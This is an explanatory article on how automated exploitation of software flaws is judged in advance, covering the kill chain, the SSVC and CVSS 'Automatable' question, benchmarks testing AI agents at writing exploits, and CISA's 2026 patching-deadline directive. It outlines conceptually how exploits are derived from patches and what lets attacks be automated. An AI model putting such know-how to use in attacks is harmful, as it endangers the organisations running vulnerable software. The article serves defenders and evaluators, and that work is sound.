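# Automated exploitation by AI agents: how it is tested in advance and how vulnerability scores account for it

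## What automated exploitation means and what "in advance" can mean

Automated exploitation means breaking into computers through software flaws, with machines doing work that human attackers would otherwise do. Two groups try to judge it before it happens. Vulnerability analysts record whether attackers could automate attacks on a newly disclosed flaw. AI evaluators test whether a language model can turn a known flaw into a working attack. On 10 June 2026 the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) issued a directive that uses the analysts' answer, among other things, to set binding patching deadlines for federal agencies. In its announcement, CISA (2026) warned that AI may further shorten the time between the release of a patch and the first attacks.

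### From a notice to an attack

Larkpost is an invented program that 20,000 law firms run on their own servers so that clients can upload documents. A security researcher discovers that Larkpost does not check the length of a file name before copying it into memory. This is a vulnerability, a flaw in software that an attacker can use to do something the software should not allow. *Vulnerability*, a page from the CERT Coordination Center (CERT/CC) at Carnegie Mellon University, defines the term more broadly as any conditions or behaviours that let someone violate a security policy, so a careless configuration can count as well as a coding mistake.

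A researcher who finds a flaw customarily tells the vendor privately and allows an agreed period for a repair before publishing the details, according to the engineering association IEEE. The flaw is a zero-day until a patch exists, whether or not the vendor knows about it. Once the vendor publishes a notice and a patch, it is a one-day. The notice carries a CVE identifier, which lets different parties know that they are discussing the same flaw, according to the CVE Program's *Terminology*. The descriptive data filed under that identifier make up the CVE record, and authorised organisations can later add to it, for instance with risk scores. At a forum in July 2026, Ray Carney of the security company Tenable said that a CVE record establishes that a vulnerability exists, but that an organisation cannot tell from the record alone whether to fix that vulnerability first, according to notes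 published by the CVE Program (2026).

The patch protects only the firms that install it, and it also helps attackers. Anyone can compare the old Larkpost with the new one, find the length check the vendor added, and infer what was wrong. In 2008, Brumley, Poosankam and colleagues argued in *Automatic Patch-Based Exploit Generation is Possible* that defenders should assume anyone who has received a patch already has an exploit. They cited a measurement of Windows Update in which about 24 hours passed before 80% of the observed internet addresses had even checked for a new patch.

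Within a day somebody posts a file with a very long name that crashes Larkpost when it receives the file. The file is a proof of concept, which is input or code that shows a vulnerability is real, often only by crashing the program. The crash is a nuisance to the firm, but it doesn't give anyone access to clients' documents. To get that access, an attacker needs a working exploit, which is code or input that uses the vulnerability to gain a concrete effect, such as running the attacker's own commands on the server.

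Turning a vulnerability into a working exploit can take many steps. Wang, Schiller and colleagues (2026) describe a vulnerability as "not yet an attack" in *ExploitGym*, a collection of test tasks for AI systems. The exploit writer may start with a few overwritten bytes, work up to reading and writing memory at chosen places, and only then reach files or run code. Brumley and colleagues use "exploit" more broadly, for any input that makes a program violate a stated safety policy, so even a crash can qualify.

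Mitigations lengthen the distance further. These are general defences that make flaws harder to exploit, including flaws nobody has found yet, whereas a patch removes one particular flaw. Three of them come up constantly:

- Address space layout randomization (ASLR) puts code and data at unpredictable places in memory. An exploit that counts on a fixed address goes astray, and Larkpost merely crashes.
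- A stack canary is a secret value stored near the address to which a function will return. An overflow that overwrites the address will normally spoil the canary too, and the program can detect this and stop.
- A sandbox confines a program, so that an attacker who takes it over still cannot reach the rest of the machine.

Suppose an attacker gets past all this and has an exploit that works reliably. So far, only one law firm is affected. To reach the others, the attacker has to repeat a sequence of seven steps, which *Intelligence-Driven Computer Network Defense* (Hutchins, Cloppert and Amin, 2011) named the intrusion kill chain. By the end of the fourth step, the attacker's code is running on the target.

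| Step | What the attacker does | Against Larkpost |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Reconnaissance | Researches, identifies and selects targets | Looks across the internet for servers running an unpatched version |
| 2. Weaponization | Joins an exploit to a malicious program in a form ready to send | Packs the exploit and a remote-control program into one upload |
| 3. Delivery | Gets the package to the target | Submits it through the firm's public upload page |
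| 4. Exploitation | Triggers the code through the flaw | Larkpost mishandles the file name and the attacker's commands run |

The remaining steps are installing lasting access, opening a channel for control, and pursuing the attacker's goal. Hutchins and colleagues, who worked at the defence company Lockheed Martin, were describing patient espionage carried out by hand. Reconnaissance often meant searching conference proceedings and mailing lists for people to write to, and the package usually arrived by email attachment, website or USB stick. They thought the chain was useful to defenders because blocking any one step stops the attack. CERT/CC has since used the first four steps to define Automatable, the yes-or-no question of whether attackers can reliably automate all four for a given vulnerability.

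Strictly, the four steps do not include writing the exploit. Weaponization, as Hutchins and colleagues define it, joins a malicious program to an exploit that the attacker already has. Someone has to write the exploit only once, but the attacker has to repeat the four steps for every target.

### Written by a machine, or run by one

"Automated exploitation" can mean that a machine writes the exploit, or that a machine runs a finished exploit against many targets without a person attending to each one. People discussing AI and hacking can easily confuse the two, but a flaw can allow either without the other.

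People wrote EternalBlue, an exploit for a flaw in Microsoft Windows. Three former operators of the US National Security Agency, speaking anonymously in a New York Times story that the NZ Herald republished in 2019, recalled that analysts spent almost a year finding the flaw and writing the code. Early versions crashed so many computers that the staff nicknamed it EternalBluescreen. The exploit later leaked, and in May 2017 criminals built it into the WannaCry ransomware, which locked up computers for payment. Microsoft explained at the time that ransomware did not normally spread fast because it relied on people opening an email or downloading a file. Exploiting this flaw required only sending a specially crafted packet to a vulnerable server. The first file listed in US-CERT's *Indicators Associated With WannaCry Ransomware* both carried the ransomware and spread it through EternalBlue.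 Within days the attack had infected computers in at least 150 countries, according to Fortune's *The Wannacry Cyber Attack Puts NSA Hacking Back Into Focus* (2017). Microsoft had released the patch on 14 March, about two months before the attack, so by then the flaw was a one-day.

CERT/CC's definition of Automatable for the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), a widely used severity score, gives a "wormable" flaw as its example of a vulnerability rated "yes".

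The opposite case is older than today's language models. Brumley and colleagues built a program that derives exploits from patches. Call the old program P, the patched one P′, and let φ be a safety policy that labels every run of a program safe or unsafe. The task is to find an input x such that

φ(P(x)) = unsafe, but φ(P′(x)) = safe.

The method compares the two versions and lists the checks that the vendor added. For each new check, it derives a formula describing the inputs that would reach the check and fail it, then passes the formula to a solver, a program that searches for values that make a formula true. Any answer is only a candidate, because some apparent changes between versions mean nothing. The last stage therefore runs the old program on the candidate under a monitor to see whether the policy is violated. In the Larkpost case, x would be a file name too long for the new length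 check. The method produced exploits for five Microsoft programs, usually within minutes.

One of the five flaws was in Internet Explorer. A browser does not normally accept incoming connections from the network, so an attacker cannot scan for vulnerable copies as they would for servers. The attacker has to lure a person to a malicious page, and even if a machine writes the exploit in a minute, the attack still has to wait for that person to visit. CERT/CC's *Automatable (SSVC)* lists being unable to search for or enumerate the vulnerable component on the network as one reason to answer no to whether a flaw is automatable.

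The case has a weakness, because *Automatic Patch-Based Exploit Generation is Possible* uses "exploit" in the loose sense. *The Coming Era of AlphaHacking?* (2018), a survey of automated attack and defence methods, observes that the exploits this method generates mainly crash the program and do not take control of it. Many of them are closer to a proof of concept than to a working exploit. But the separation does not depend on how good the machine-written exploit is. The tasks that Wang and colleagues set include 193 flaws in the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system. In these tasks, the AI system starts with its own restricted process already running inside the target machine, and a working exploit turns that limited access into full control. The exploit's owner cannot use it on strangers' machines without a second flaw, or a stolen password, to provide the limited access.

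### A property of a flaw and an ability of a system

An analyst who answers the Automatable question for Larkpost judges whether existing attackers in general could automate steps 1 to 4 against that flaw. An evaluator who gives a model the Larkpost proof of concept and asks for a working exploit is assessing the model. Such an evaluation tests one system on a sample of flaws, which may or may not include Larkpost.

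Different people do the two jobs. Vulnerability analysts work at coordination centres such as CERT/CC, at CISA, and in the organisations that run the software. CISA publishes answers for many CVEs through its Vulnrichment programme. VulnCheck, a company that sells vulnerability data, points out that federal agencies have to work out the rest themselves. AI models are assessed by their developers, academic groups, and government institutes such as the UK's AI Security Institute, often working together. Academic researchers designed *ExploitGym* and its methods, while staff at Anthropic, OpenAI and Google commented on the design, arranged access to their models and helped to run some of the experiments. Outsiders can seldom test an unreleased model without such help, but it also gives the companies a role in measuring their own products.

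These tests usually evaluate an AI agent, a language model that runs commands and uses tools over many steps towards a goal. The agent depends on a scaffold, the software around the model that supplies its tools, memory and working loop. At the CVE Program's forum, Deana O'Meara of the chip maker NVIDIA said that the results of AI-assisted security work depend heavily on this software, which she called the harness, and not simply on the model. So an evaluator who reports what "a model" can do has measured that model in a particular scaffold with a particular budget.

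The two judgements are related because a working exploit for Larkpost, whether written by an agent or a person, proves to the analyst that the flaw is exploitable. Brumley and colleagues already suggested that vendors might use machine-written exploits to decide which bugs to fix first. But a working exploit does not show whether finding and reaching the vulnerable servers requires human help.

### In advance of what

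For a flaw, "in advance" means before anyone has seen attacks on it. The Larkpost analyst answers on the day after the notice, using the notice, the patch and perhaps a proof of concept. Once attacks are reported, there is no need to predict whether attackers will bother. Stakeholder-Specific Vulnerability Categorization (SSVC), the method that includes Automatable, has a separate entry for that situation. In CERT/CC's *What is SSVC?*, the label "active" requires shared, reliable evidence that real attackers are using an exploit. CISA also keeps a catalog of Known Exploited Vulnerabilities (KEV), and CERT/CC's *How to Use the CISA Response Timeline SSVC Decision Tree* shows a KEV listing as a separate input to the federal deadlines, alongside Automatable.

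An analyst can assess a vulnerability before there is public evidence of attacks and still be years behind the first attacker. According to former operators, the NSA kept EternalBlue for more than five years and used it in many missions before Microsoft had a patch.

For an AI system, "in advance" means before the developer releases the model, while it can still hold the model back, restrict who may use it, or add safeguards. Wang and colleagues ran their main experiments under trusted-access programmes with the safeguards switched off, to measure what the models could do, which may be more than a public version will do. Such tests typically use old flaws. For part of the kernel set, human-written exploits and detailed explanations already existed. A pre-release test can therefore take place before the model is released but after every flaw in the test is known. The Larkpost analyst, by contrast,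 has a new flaw and must consider models that attackers may have been using for months.

The state of those models matters to the analyst because the right answer about a flaw can change while the flaw stays the same. CERT/CC asks for the analyst's best understanding of plausible scenarios "at the time of the analysis". A no means that the analyst could not sketch a plausible path through all four steps, and CERT/CC says explicitly that it does not mean automation is inconceivable. If every law firm has configured Larkpost a little differently, and a skilled person needs an afternoon to adapt the exploit to each server, the analyst can answer no, because CERT/CC lists human direction for each target as a reason for a no. If an AI agent later does the adapting unattended, that reason no longer applies, even though Larkpost's code has not changed. If the firms had instead kept Larkpost on internal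 networks, a better exploit writer would make no difference to reconnaissance, though another flaw that let attackers in from outside might.

The remaining question is whose tools count. Brumley and colleagues called it a fundamental tenet of security to estimate attackers' capabilities conservatively, which means assuming that they can do whatever somebody has shown to be possible. By that rule, the answer for Larkpost becomes yes as soon as one laboratory demonstrates an agent that adapts the exploit. Under CERT/CC's term "plausible", one can still ask whether attackers could have such an agent yet. Access is uneven among defenders. At the July forum, Ken Williams of the technology company Broadcom said that frontier cybersecurity models take money, computing budgets and infrastructure that many organisations and researchers lack. Access presumably varies among attackers too, but a tool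 can spread quickly. EternalBlue was once the private tool of a single agency, and criminals were using it within weeks of the leak.

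## Deciding whether one vulnerability can be exploited automatically

The Larkpost analyst must answer yes or no to CERT/CC's question: "Can an attacker reliably automate creating exploitation events for this vulnerability?" An exploitation event is one successful use of the flaw against one target. The answer is yes if attackers can reliably automate all four kill chain steps from reconnaissance to exploitation, and no otherwise.

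*Prioritizing Vulnerability Response* (Spring, Householder and colleagues, 2021) explains that a complicated flaw may make an automated exploit slower to build, but that Automatable covers only whether automation is possible. The report set out version 2 of SSVC, which gave the question its present name.

### Four steps and four ways to fail

CERT/CC gives one example of why the answer might be no at each step, so the analyst can go through the steps in order and look for anything that would stop a machine from doing each one.

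Attackers cannot automate reconnaissance if they cannot search for the vulnerable component on the network. They can search for Larkpost, because law firms put its upload page on the open internet for their clients. For a less familiar product, CISA (2022) suggests checking Shodan, a search engine for internet-connected devices, to see whether other operators commonly expose it. CERT/CC warns, though, that for most flaws an open port is not enough to make the first three steps automatable. If two hosts out of two million expose a service by mistake, CERT/CC does not count discovery as automatable. An attacker with a scanner could presumably still find those two, but the analyst is supposed to judge the product as people normally run it.

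Weaponization fails when a person has to direct it for each target, as with the differently configured Larkpost servers described earlier. Delivery fails when it needs a channel that widely deployed network security settings block. Larkpost passes the delivery step because the attack arrives through the same upload page as the clients' documents, and a firm cannot close that page without giving up the service.

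Exploitation is the doubtful step for Larkpost. CERT/CC lets an analyst answer "no" where default mitigations such as ASLR make exploitation unreliable, and ASLR is designed to make errors like this one, where an overlong file name overwrites memory, hard to exploit. Neither CERT/CC nor CISA says what success rate counts as reliable, so much is left to the analyst's judgment. An exploit that works one time in ten would probably fail against one chosen firm, but an attacker who tried it on all 20,000 firms would still get into about 2,000.

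### How much proof the analyst needs

CERT/CC asks the analyst to sketch how the attack could be automated, without having to build it. Convincing pseudocode for each of the four steps is enough to answer yes, as is working code that demonstrably automates them all. The sketch has to account for widely used defences on the network and on the machines. If any step cannot be automated, the analyst can stop and answer no.

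A yes requires four successes, but two presumptions favour that answer. CERT/CC expects a yes for any flaw that allows remote code execution (running code on the target from another machine) or command injection (slipping commands into input that the program passes on for execution). If nothing is known, CERT/CC's *Gathering Information about Automatable* recommends assuming yes as the safer answer.

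CISA's version of SSVC also has no "unknown" value, but when information is missing, its analysts choose the most reasonable assumption based on earlier events. CISA concedes that this requires reliable historical evidence. Suppose a vendor publishes a two-line notice about an obscure product. An analyst who follows CERT/CC writes yes, while one who follows CISA and remembers that similar flaws mostly turned out to be hard to automate writes no. Anyone who later sees only that no cannot tell whether it rests on such an assumption or on a careful analysis of the steps. Spring and colleagues had suggested publishing every value that was still possible. Their notation let an analyst record that a vulnerability had one of two values and not a third.

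CERT/CC's own rules don't clearly cover an analyst with partial knowledge. The answer is no if the analyst could not sketch a plausible path to automated exploitation, but yes if the analyst knows nothing at all. An analyst who knows a little about Larkpost, but not enough to complete the sketch, could defend either answer. Yes is the more cautious answer, and the choice has some practical effect because federal patching deadlines now depend on it.

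### Logins, clicks and chains

Under CISA's shortcut, an analyst answers no if at least one effective barrier prevents the vulnerability from being wormable. CISA's main example is a login, because a worm usually can't spread if the attacker must already have an account on the vulnerable system. CISA therefore expects a yes only for *unauthenticated* remote code execution, whereas CERT/CC expects a yes for remote code execution in general. If Larkpost accepted uploads only from clients who had signed in, CISA's analyst would probably answer no.

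Spring and colleagues treat the need for a click differently from the need for a login. They argue that most people click on links in emails as part of their normal work, so an attacker can treat these clicks as automatic. They call the need for a click a "stochastic" barrier, one that stops some attempts and lets others through, and they intended Automatable to cover only firm barriers. On this view, the need for a victim to visit a page is not enough to rate the Internet Explorer flaw in the previous section "no" for Automatable. The better reason for a "no" is that attackers cannot scan the network for browsers. Even that reason seems weak when an attacker can email a link to millions of addresses without knowing who is vulnerable. CERT/CC's guidance does not really resolve the case.

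Attackers can also remove barriers by combining vulnerabilities. Suppose vulnerability A is in a product that usually sits on internal networks, where outside scans cannot reach it. On its own, A fails at reconnaissance. But if attackers can reliably use another vulnerability, B, to reach A, and B is itself automatable, CERT/CC treats reconnaissance for A as automated. The analyst must still assess weaponization, delivery and exploitation before rating A as automatable.

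CISA applies the same idea to logins. If another unpatched flaw in the same system easily gives a remote attacker a guest account, requiring an account no longer provides protection. The answer for A can therefore depend on how many organisations have patched B. Once nearly all have, an analyst might reasonably change the answer for A back to no, even though the code containing A has not changed.

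### From Virulence to CVSS

In the first version of SSVC, the question was called Virulence. CERT/CC defined it as the speed at which attackers could exploit the vulnerability, with the values "slow" and "rapid", but the descriptions of those values were about automation. "Rapid" meant that attackers could reliably automate the same four steps, and it was the default for vulnerabilities that allowed remote code execution or command injection. Spring and colleagues changed the name in version 2 to be more direct and to avoid a metaphor from epidemiology.

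The new name also fits the test better, because the test is about automation rather than speed. Speed and automation usually go together, but a skilled team can attack one target quickly by hand, and an automated campaign can run slowly to avoid notice. CISA still introduces Automatable as the "ease and speed" with which an attacker can cause exploitation events.

CVSS then adopted the question in version 4.0, which became available on 1 November 2023, according to Red Hat's *FIRST announces CVSS v4.0 release*. It reads "Can an attacker automate exploitation events for this vulnerability across multiple targets?" and uses the same four steps. CERT/CC's *Automatable (CVSS)* explains that the SSVC and CVSS versions of the question were developed together and that CERT/CC intends them to be interchangeable. The phrase "across multiple targets" only makes explicit what the SSVC wording implies.

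CVSS adds a third value, "Not Defined", for analysts who have not answered. SSVC has no such value, so an organisation that copies CVSS data into an SSVC table has to change every "Not Defined" to a yes or no. CERT/CC's default for missing knowledge would make it a yes.

Many analysts have little reason to fill in the Automatable field. FIRST's *Common Vulnerability Scoring System* specifies that supplemental metrics, which include Automatable, do not modify the final score. Two flaws that differ only in whether attackers can automate their exploitation therefore get the same CVSS score. *Anatomy of a CVSS v4.0 Vector String*, a guide to the notation, lists eleven base metrics as required and everything after them as optional. *CVSS V4.0*, from Spain's national cybersecurity institute, INCIBE, describes the supplemental values as primarily internal information.

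### Utility

In SSVC the answer does affect the result. Software suppliers combine it with Value Density, a judgement of how much an attacker gains from a single successful attack. Value is "diffuse" when the compromised system has limited resources, as a personal phone or email account does, and "concentrated" when it has many, as a database or a cloud provider's servers do. As a rule of thumb, Spring and colleagues suggest asking whether professionals look after the system, though they make an exception for encrypted messaging apps, whose contents are uniquely valuable to law enforcement. The two answers together give the vulnerability's Utility, meaning its usefulness to an attacker.

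| | Attackers cannot automate the four steps | Attackers can automate them |
|---|---|---|
| Diffuse value | Laborious | Efficient |
| Concentrated value | Efficient | Super effective |

A Larkpost server holds the confidential papers of a whole law firm, so its value is concentrated. The flaw's Utility is therefore "super effective" if the Automatable answer is yes, and "efficient" if it is no. This rating can decide whether CERT/CC coordinates the response. If a report is already public, CERT/CC declines to coordinate unless the flaw affects several suppliers, significantly threatens public safety and has super effective Utility.

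Organisations that only run the software use Automatable directly. If attackers can automate everything from reconnaissance to exploitation, CERT/CC advises these organisations against rating the system's exposure as "small", because the usual deployment must be fairly reachable.

Spring and colleagues tried to check Utility against the prices that exploit buyers such as Zerodium published. Within one system, such as Windows or WhatsApp, exploits that automated more of the kill chain had higher prices. Price differences between systems were harder to interpret because they also reflected how many exploits were already for sale and what the buyer's customers wanted to break into.

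They considered Utility mostly static and recommended checking it every six months. They wrote that it would change only if a product's market share or usual deployment changed meaningfully, and did not list new attack tools as a possible cause.

### Three vulnerabilities worked through

Spring and colleagues published SSVC values for nine real vulnerabilities. They listed Utility but not Automatable, though some of the Automatable values can be inferred from the table above. If Utility is "super effective", Automatable must be yes, and if it is "laborious", Automatable must be no.

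CVE-2017-5638 is a flaw in how Apache Struts 2, a framework for building web applications, handles file uploads. It let remote attackers run commands by sending crafted headers, and attackers were doing so in March 2017. For reconnaissance, attackers can contact public web servers in bulk. Weaponization needs no new human work for each server, because the same kind of header works on many of them. Delivery is an ordinary web request, which a public web server has to accept. At the exploitation step, the server runs a command that the attacker supplies, so there is no memory address to guess and ASLR is no obstacle. The vulnerability can therefore be exploited automatically, which agrees with its published Utility value of "super effective".

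CVE-2015-1014 affects Schneider Electric software on servers that supervise industrial equipment. To exploit it, an attacker with local access must place a crafted library file in the server's system directory, where the program may open it and run the attacker's code. Even if an attacker could find such servers by scanning, they could not deliver the file through the network service itself. The vulnerability therefore does not count as automatable, which fits its published value of "laborious". Chaining it with another vulnerability could in principle change that, but an attacker who can already write to a server's system directory remotely would gain little from this flaw.

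CVE-2014-0751 is a flaw in CIMPLICITY, a GE product for monitoring and controlling industrial plants. It lets remote attackers execute code by sending a crafted message to a particular network port. CERT/CC presumes that flaws allowing remote code execution can be exploited automatically, but Spring and colleagues list this one as laborious, which means it cannot. Their most likely reason is that reconnaissance is hard to automate here. They rate the exposure of the affected system as "controlled", and CERT/CC holds that scanning probably fails for systems that are not usually open to incoming traffic. An analyst can therefore start from CERT/CC's presumption but also has to know how people deploy the product.

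The same entry's Utility rating of "laborious" is questionable because it also requires diffuse value, an odd description of plant-control software that professional operators look after. If the software's value is concentrated, its Utility should be "efficient". The answer to whether the vulnerability can be exploited automatically would still be no, but the rating suggests that even the people who designed the categories did not apply them mechanically.

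### How far raters agree

Spring and colleagues tested agreement on an early draft of SSVC. Six analysts, five of them authors of the method, rated the nine vulnerabilities from identical information sheets. The team measured agreement with Fleiss' κ,

κ = (P − Pₑ) / (1 − Pₑ),

where P is the agreement they observed and Pₑ is the agreement that chance alone would produce. A κ of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no better than chance. The analysts reached 0.81 on whether anyone was exploiting the flaw and 0.68 on its technical impact, but only 0.12 on its effect on safety.

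None of these figures is for Automatable. One of the draft's questions, about a product's value to its supplier, scored a poor 0.26. The team replaced it with Utility after the test and did not run the experiment again, so the published Utility values for the nine flaws are presumably a later judgement rather than the result of six people's votes. The identical information sheets would also have raised any agreement score. In earlier informal trials, analysts who disagreed about an answer had often disagreed about the situation itself, because they had searched for information in different ways.

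Machines offer consistency, and they cover more ground. At the data vendor VulnCheck, Garrity, in *Helping Enterprises & Governments Adopt Stakeholder Specific Vulnerability Categorization (SSVC)*, describes a rule that produces the answer from existing data. The rule gives yes when a vulnerability meets all of these conditions, and no otherwise:

- The attack works over a network.
- The attacker needs no privileges beforehand.
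- No user has to do anything.
- CVSS rates the attack complexity as low.
- The flaw is not a memory corruption flaw.

Using rules like these, VulnCheck had SSVC answers for 244,866 CVEs, compared with 64,142 from CISA. Most of the conditions are reasonable proxies for the four steps. Spring and colleagues thought that delivery was likely to be automatable if an attack worked over the network and needed no privileges. But the condition on users treats any required click as preventing automation, which they had argued against. Excluding memory corruption is a crude substitute for asking whether default mitigations work. Larkpost would get a no under this rule even if somebody published code that automated all four steps, although CERT/CC considers such code sufficient proof of a yes. The rule also doesn't account for how people normally deploy a product, so it can give a yes for a flaw like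 the one in CIMPLICITY.

VulnCheck's answers match CISA's fairly well, agreeing with 88.9% of CISA's yes answers and 92.3% of its no answers. But if yes is the rarer answer, VulnCheck's yes answers may contradict CISA more often than these rates suggest. In a hypothetical set of 10,000 flaws where CISA answered yes for 2,000, VulnCheck's rule would give yes to 1,778 of those and to 616 of the other 8,000, so about a quarter of its yes answers would contradict CISA. Garrity reports that a manual audit of mismatches often found inconsistencies on CISA's side. That is plausible for answers that people enter by hand, but VulnCheck sells the competing data and Garrity gives no count.

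Language models have done worse than the fixed rule appears to, though the measures differ and the models in question are old. Al Haddad, Ikram and colleagues (2025), in *Prompting the Priorities*, gave 384 vulnerabilities to four inexpensive models, among them GPT-4o mini and Gemini 1.5 Flash, and compared the replies with CISA's published answers. They tried twelve styles of prompt and repeated each query three times. Their measure was the F1 score,

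F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall).

F1 combines precision and recall. When yes is the answer to detect, precision is the share of the model's yes answers that are correct, and recall is the share of true yes cases that the model finds. The best F1 for Automatable was 0.66, from Gemini with worked examples of reasoning in the prompt. The best F1 for whether anyone was exploiting the flaw was 0.79. Al Haddad and colleagues say the gap is partly because public databases document exploitation well, whereas a model has to infer from a free-text description whether an attacker could script the attack.

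How good a score of 0.66 is depends on p, the share of cases where the correct answer is yes. A rater that always answered yes would have perfect recall and a precision of p, so it would score 2p / (1 + p). That is 0.33 if p is a fifth and 0.67 if p is half. The score also assumes that CISA's answers are correct, including any that Garrity's audit would dispute.

*A Temporal Paradox in Software Vulnerability Prioritization* (Al Haddad, Ikram and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up with three of the four models, found that the models tended to score higher across the SSVC questions on vulnerabilities that appeared after their training data ended. This is surprising because the models could have memorised assessments of older vulnerabilities in training. The researchers suspect that outdated early reports and superseded ratings in the training data misled the models about the older cases. That explanation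 is a guess, because the two halves of the sample may also differ in other ways. The follow-up's 124,416 queries cost 275 dollars, so cost is no obstacle to repeating the exercise with current models.

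## How the US government turns that answer into a patching deadline

Suppose a federal agency runs Larkpost on a server that anyone on the internet can reach. Nobody has reported attacks yet, but a working exploit would give an attacker full control of the program. Under CISA's June 2026 directive, Binding Operational Directive 26-04 (BOD 26-04), the agency has three days to fix the flaw if the answer to Automatable is yes, and fourteen days if it is no.

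### Whom the directive binds and what it replaced

A binding operational directive is a compulsory order to federal civilian agencies about the security of their information systems. CISA's *BOD 26-04* (2026) exempts national security systems and certain systems of the Department of War and the intelligence agencies. According to the full text, which the threat-intelligence company Red Sky Alliance reposted, the directive covers systems that other organisations run for an agency. It binds contractors only through their contracts, which agencies must now review.

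The directive revoked two earlier ones. BOD 19-02, from 2019, covered systems reachable from the internet. BOD 22-01, from 2021, created the KEV catalog and ordered agencies to fix the flaws listed in it. Agencies generally had two weeks to fix a listed flaw if its CVE was recent and six months if it was old, according to Tenable's FAQ (2026). CISA sometimes set shorter deadlines without much explanation. Tod Beardsley, who used to run the KEV section at CISA, wrote that it was "always a little mysterious" when an entry gave agencies one day or seven, as quoted in Federal News Network's *AI directive focuses patching efforts on ‘highest risk’ vulnerabilities* (2026).

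CISA says it made the change partly because of AI. Chris Butera, the agency's acting head of cybersecurity, told reporters that "defenders cannot afford to take weeks to patch systems that can be autonomously exploited", according to AFCEA's *CISA Issues Binding Directive on Security Updates to Federal Agencies*. The directive also follows an executive order on AI that President Trump signed the week before. Butera wrote a blog post about the directive with Jonathan Spring, the lead author of the SSVC report described earlier and now a senior technical adviser at CISA. They argued that AI was speeding up the discovery of flaws while defenders were already falling behind. They cited figures from Verizon's yearly report on data breaches, which CyberScoop's *CISA directive orders agencies to prioritize vulnerability patching in a new way* reproduces. In 2025 organisations fully fixed only 26%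 of KEV flaws, down from 38% the year before, and the median time for a full fix rose to 43 days.

Agencies had to update their policies at once and their procedures within 60 days, by 9 August. They have 180 days, until 7 December 2026, to start meeting the new deadlines. KEV entries were an exception because agencies already had to follow the catalog's dates in the first phase. CISA used the short window almost immediately for a flaw in Ivanti Sentry, an internet-facing gateway. The flaw became public on 9 June and entered the catalog on 11 June with a deadline of Sunday 14 June, since the directive counts calendar days.

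### The four variables

Each deadline depends on four questions with two possible answers each.

| Variable | Question | Who supplies the answer |
|---|---|---|
| In KEV | Does CISA list the vulnerability in its KEV catalog? | CISA |
| Publicly exposed | Can untrusted people reach this machine over a public network? | The agency, with help from CISA's scans |
| Automatable | Can attackers reliably automate kill chain steps 1 to 4? | CISA, through Vulnrichment |
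| Technical impact | Does the attacker gain partial or total control? | CISA, through Vulnrichment |

Unlike the other three factors, which describe the vulnerability, exposure depends on the machine, so the same flaw can have different deadlines on two servers. Agencies must keep a running inventory of what outsiders can reach. If one scanning method finds a machine exposed and another doesn't, the directive requires the agency to record it as exposed.

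CISA can add a vulnerability to its Known Exploited Vulnerabilities (KEV) catalog even if no attack on it has succeeded. The agency counts both attempted and successful attacks as active exploitation, a spokesperson confirmed to Greig (2026) in *CISA warns of PHP bug exploitation attempts*. On 5 December 2026, the catalog held 1,814 entries with due dates, according to 0dayNews' unofficial tracker, *CISA KEV remediation deadlines*.

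The directive keeps only part of SSVC. The original method distinguishes between no exploitation, a public proof of concept, and active exploitation, while BOD 26-04 considers only whether the flaw is in KEV. *SSVC just got teeth. Half the decision was never in the CVE* (Verma and Hindman, 2026) points out that a proof of concept now matters only indirectly, as evidence for the Automatable answer. The same must hold for a working exploit that an AI agent writes in a laboratory. Until somebody uses it in an attack, it can shorten a deadline only by changing an analyst's assessment of automation or impact. CISA also dropped SSVC's questions about the organisation's mission and public well-being, and added exposure as a factor.

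Technical impact is total if the exploit gives full control of the vulnerable software or reliably reveals login credentials. Crashing a program counts as partial, and so does a chance of full control so small that the attacker can't reasonably make enough attempts to succeed.

For Larkpost, one judgement about ASLR can therefore change two variables. An analyst may think the exploit nearly always crashes the program and that attackers cannot retry often enough to succeed. That analyst can answer "no" to Automatable and "partial" for impact, which gives an exposed server a 60-day patching deadline. A colleague who thinks repeated attempts will work can answer "yes" and "total", which shortens the deadline to three days.

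### All sixteen combinations

CERT/CC publishes the directive's rules as a decision table. "Next upgrade" means the agency can wait until the machine's next scheduled major upgrade or rebuild.

| In KEV | Publicly exposed | Automatable | Technical impact | Deadline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No | No | No | Partial | Next upgrade |
| Yes | No | No | Partial | 14 days |
| No | Yes | No | Partial | 60 days |
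| No | No | Yes | Partial | 60 days |
| No | No | No | Total | Next upgrade |
| Yes | Yes | No | Partial | 14 days |
| Yes | No | Yes | Partial | 14 days |
| No | Yes | Yes | Partial | 14 days |
| Yes | No | No | Total | 14 days |
| No | Yes | No | Total | 14 days |
| No | No | Yes | Total | 60 days |
| Yes | Yes | Yes | Partial | 3 days |
| Yes | Yes | No | Total | 3 days and forensic triage |
| Yes | No | Yes | Total | 3 days and forensic triage |
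| No | Yes | Yes | Total | 3 days |
| Yes | Yes | Yes | Total | 3 days and forensic triage |

A flaw must be patched within three days if at least three of these conditions hold: it is listed in KEV, it is on an exposed machine, it is automatable, or its impact is total. Any flaw in KEV has a deadline of 14 days or less. Agencies can wait until the next upgrade to patch a flaw only if it is not in KEV, not on an exposed machine and not automatable. They can then wait even if its impact is total.

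Forensic triage means checking whether someone has already broken into the machine. Three rows require it, all for flaws that are in KEV, have total impact, and are also exposed, automatable or both. Several summaries get this wrong. The law firm Wiley's *CISA Directive Highlights Risk-Based Vulnerability Management* (2026) and CyberScoop mention triage only for flaws that meet all four criteria. Tenable says triage is required for every KEV flaw with total impact, but such a flaw has a 14-day deadline and no triage requirement if it is neither exposed nor automatable.

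The triage takes up much of the three days. Under CISA's guidance, as summarised in Inside Privacy's *CISA Releases Binding Operational Directive on Prioritizing Security Updates Based on Risk*, the timeline begins when the flaw enters KEV. Within two hours the agency should work out whether triage applies and call in its response team. During the first day it should copy the contents of the machine's memory, which are lost when the power goes off, and only then install the patch. It should also start containing the affected systems that day, without alerting the intruder too early. Analysts look for signs of intrusion on the second day and write a report on the third.

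The deadline runs from the day CISA adds the flaw to KEV or the day the agency finds it on a machine and records it in the federal monitoring dashboard, whichever comes first. Publication of the CVE does not start it. The rule is awkward when a KEV listing comes late. Suppose an agency recorded a flaw 20 days ago and had 60 days to fix it, but CISA now adds the flaw to KEV, which cuts the limit to 14 days. Under a literal reading of the rule, the agency is already six days late. In practice, CISA prints a due date in each KEV entry, and presumably that date applies.

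### Changing only the Automatable answer

The table can also show how much the analyst's answer is worth. The rows below hold the other three variables fixed.

| In KEV | Publicly exposed | Technical impact | If not automatable | If automatable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No | No | Partial | Next upgrade | 60 days |
| No | No | Total | Next upgrade | 60 days |
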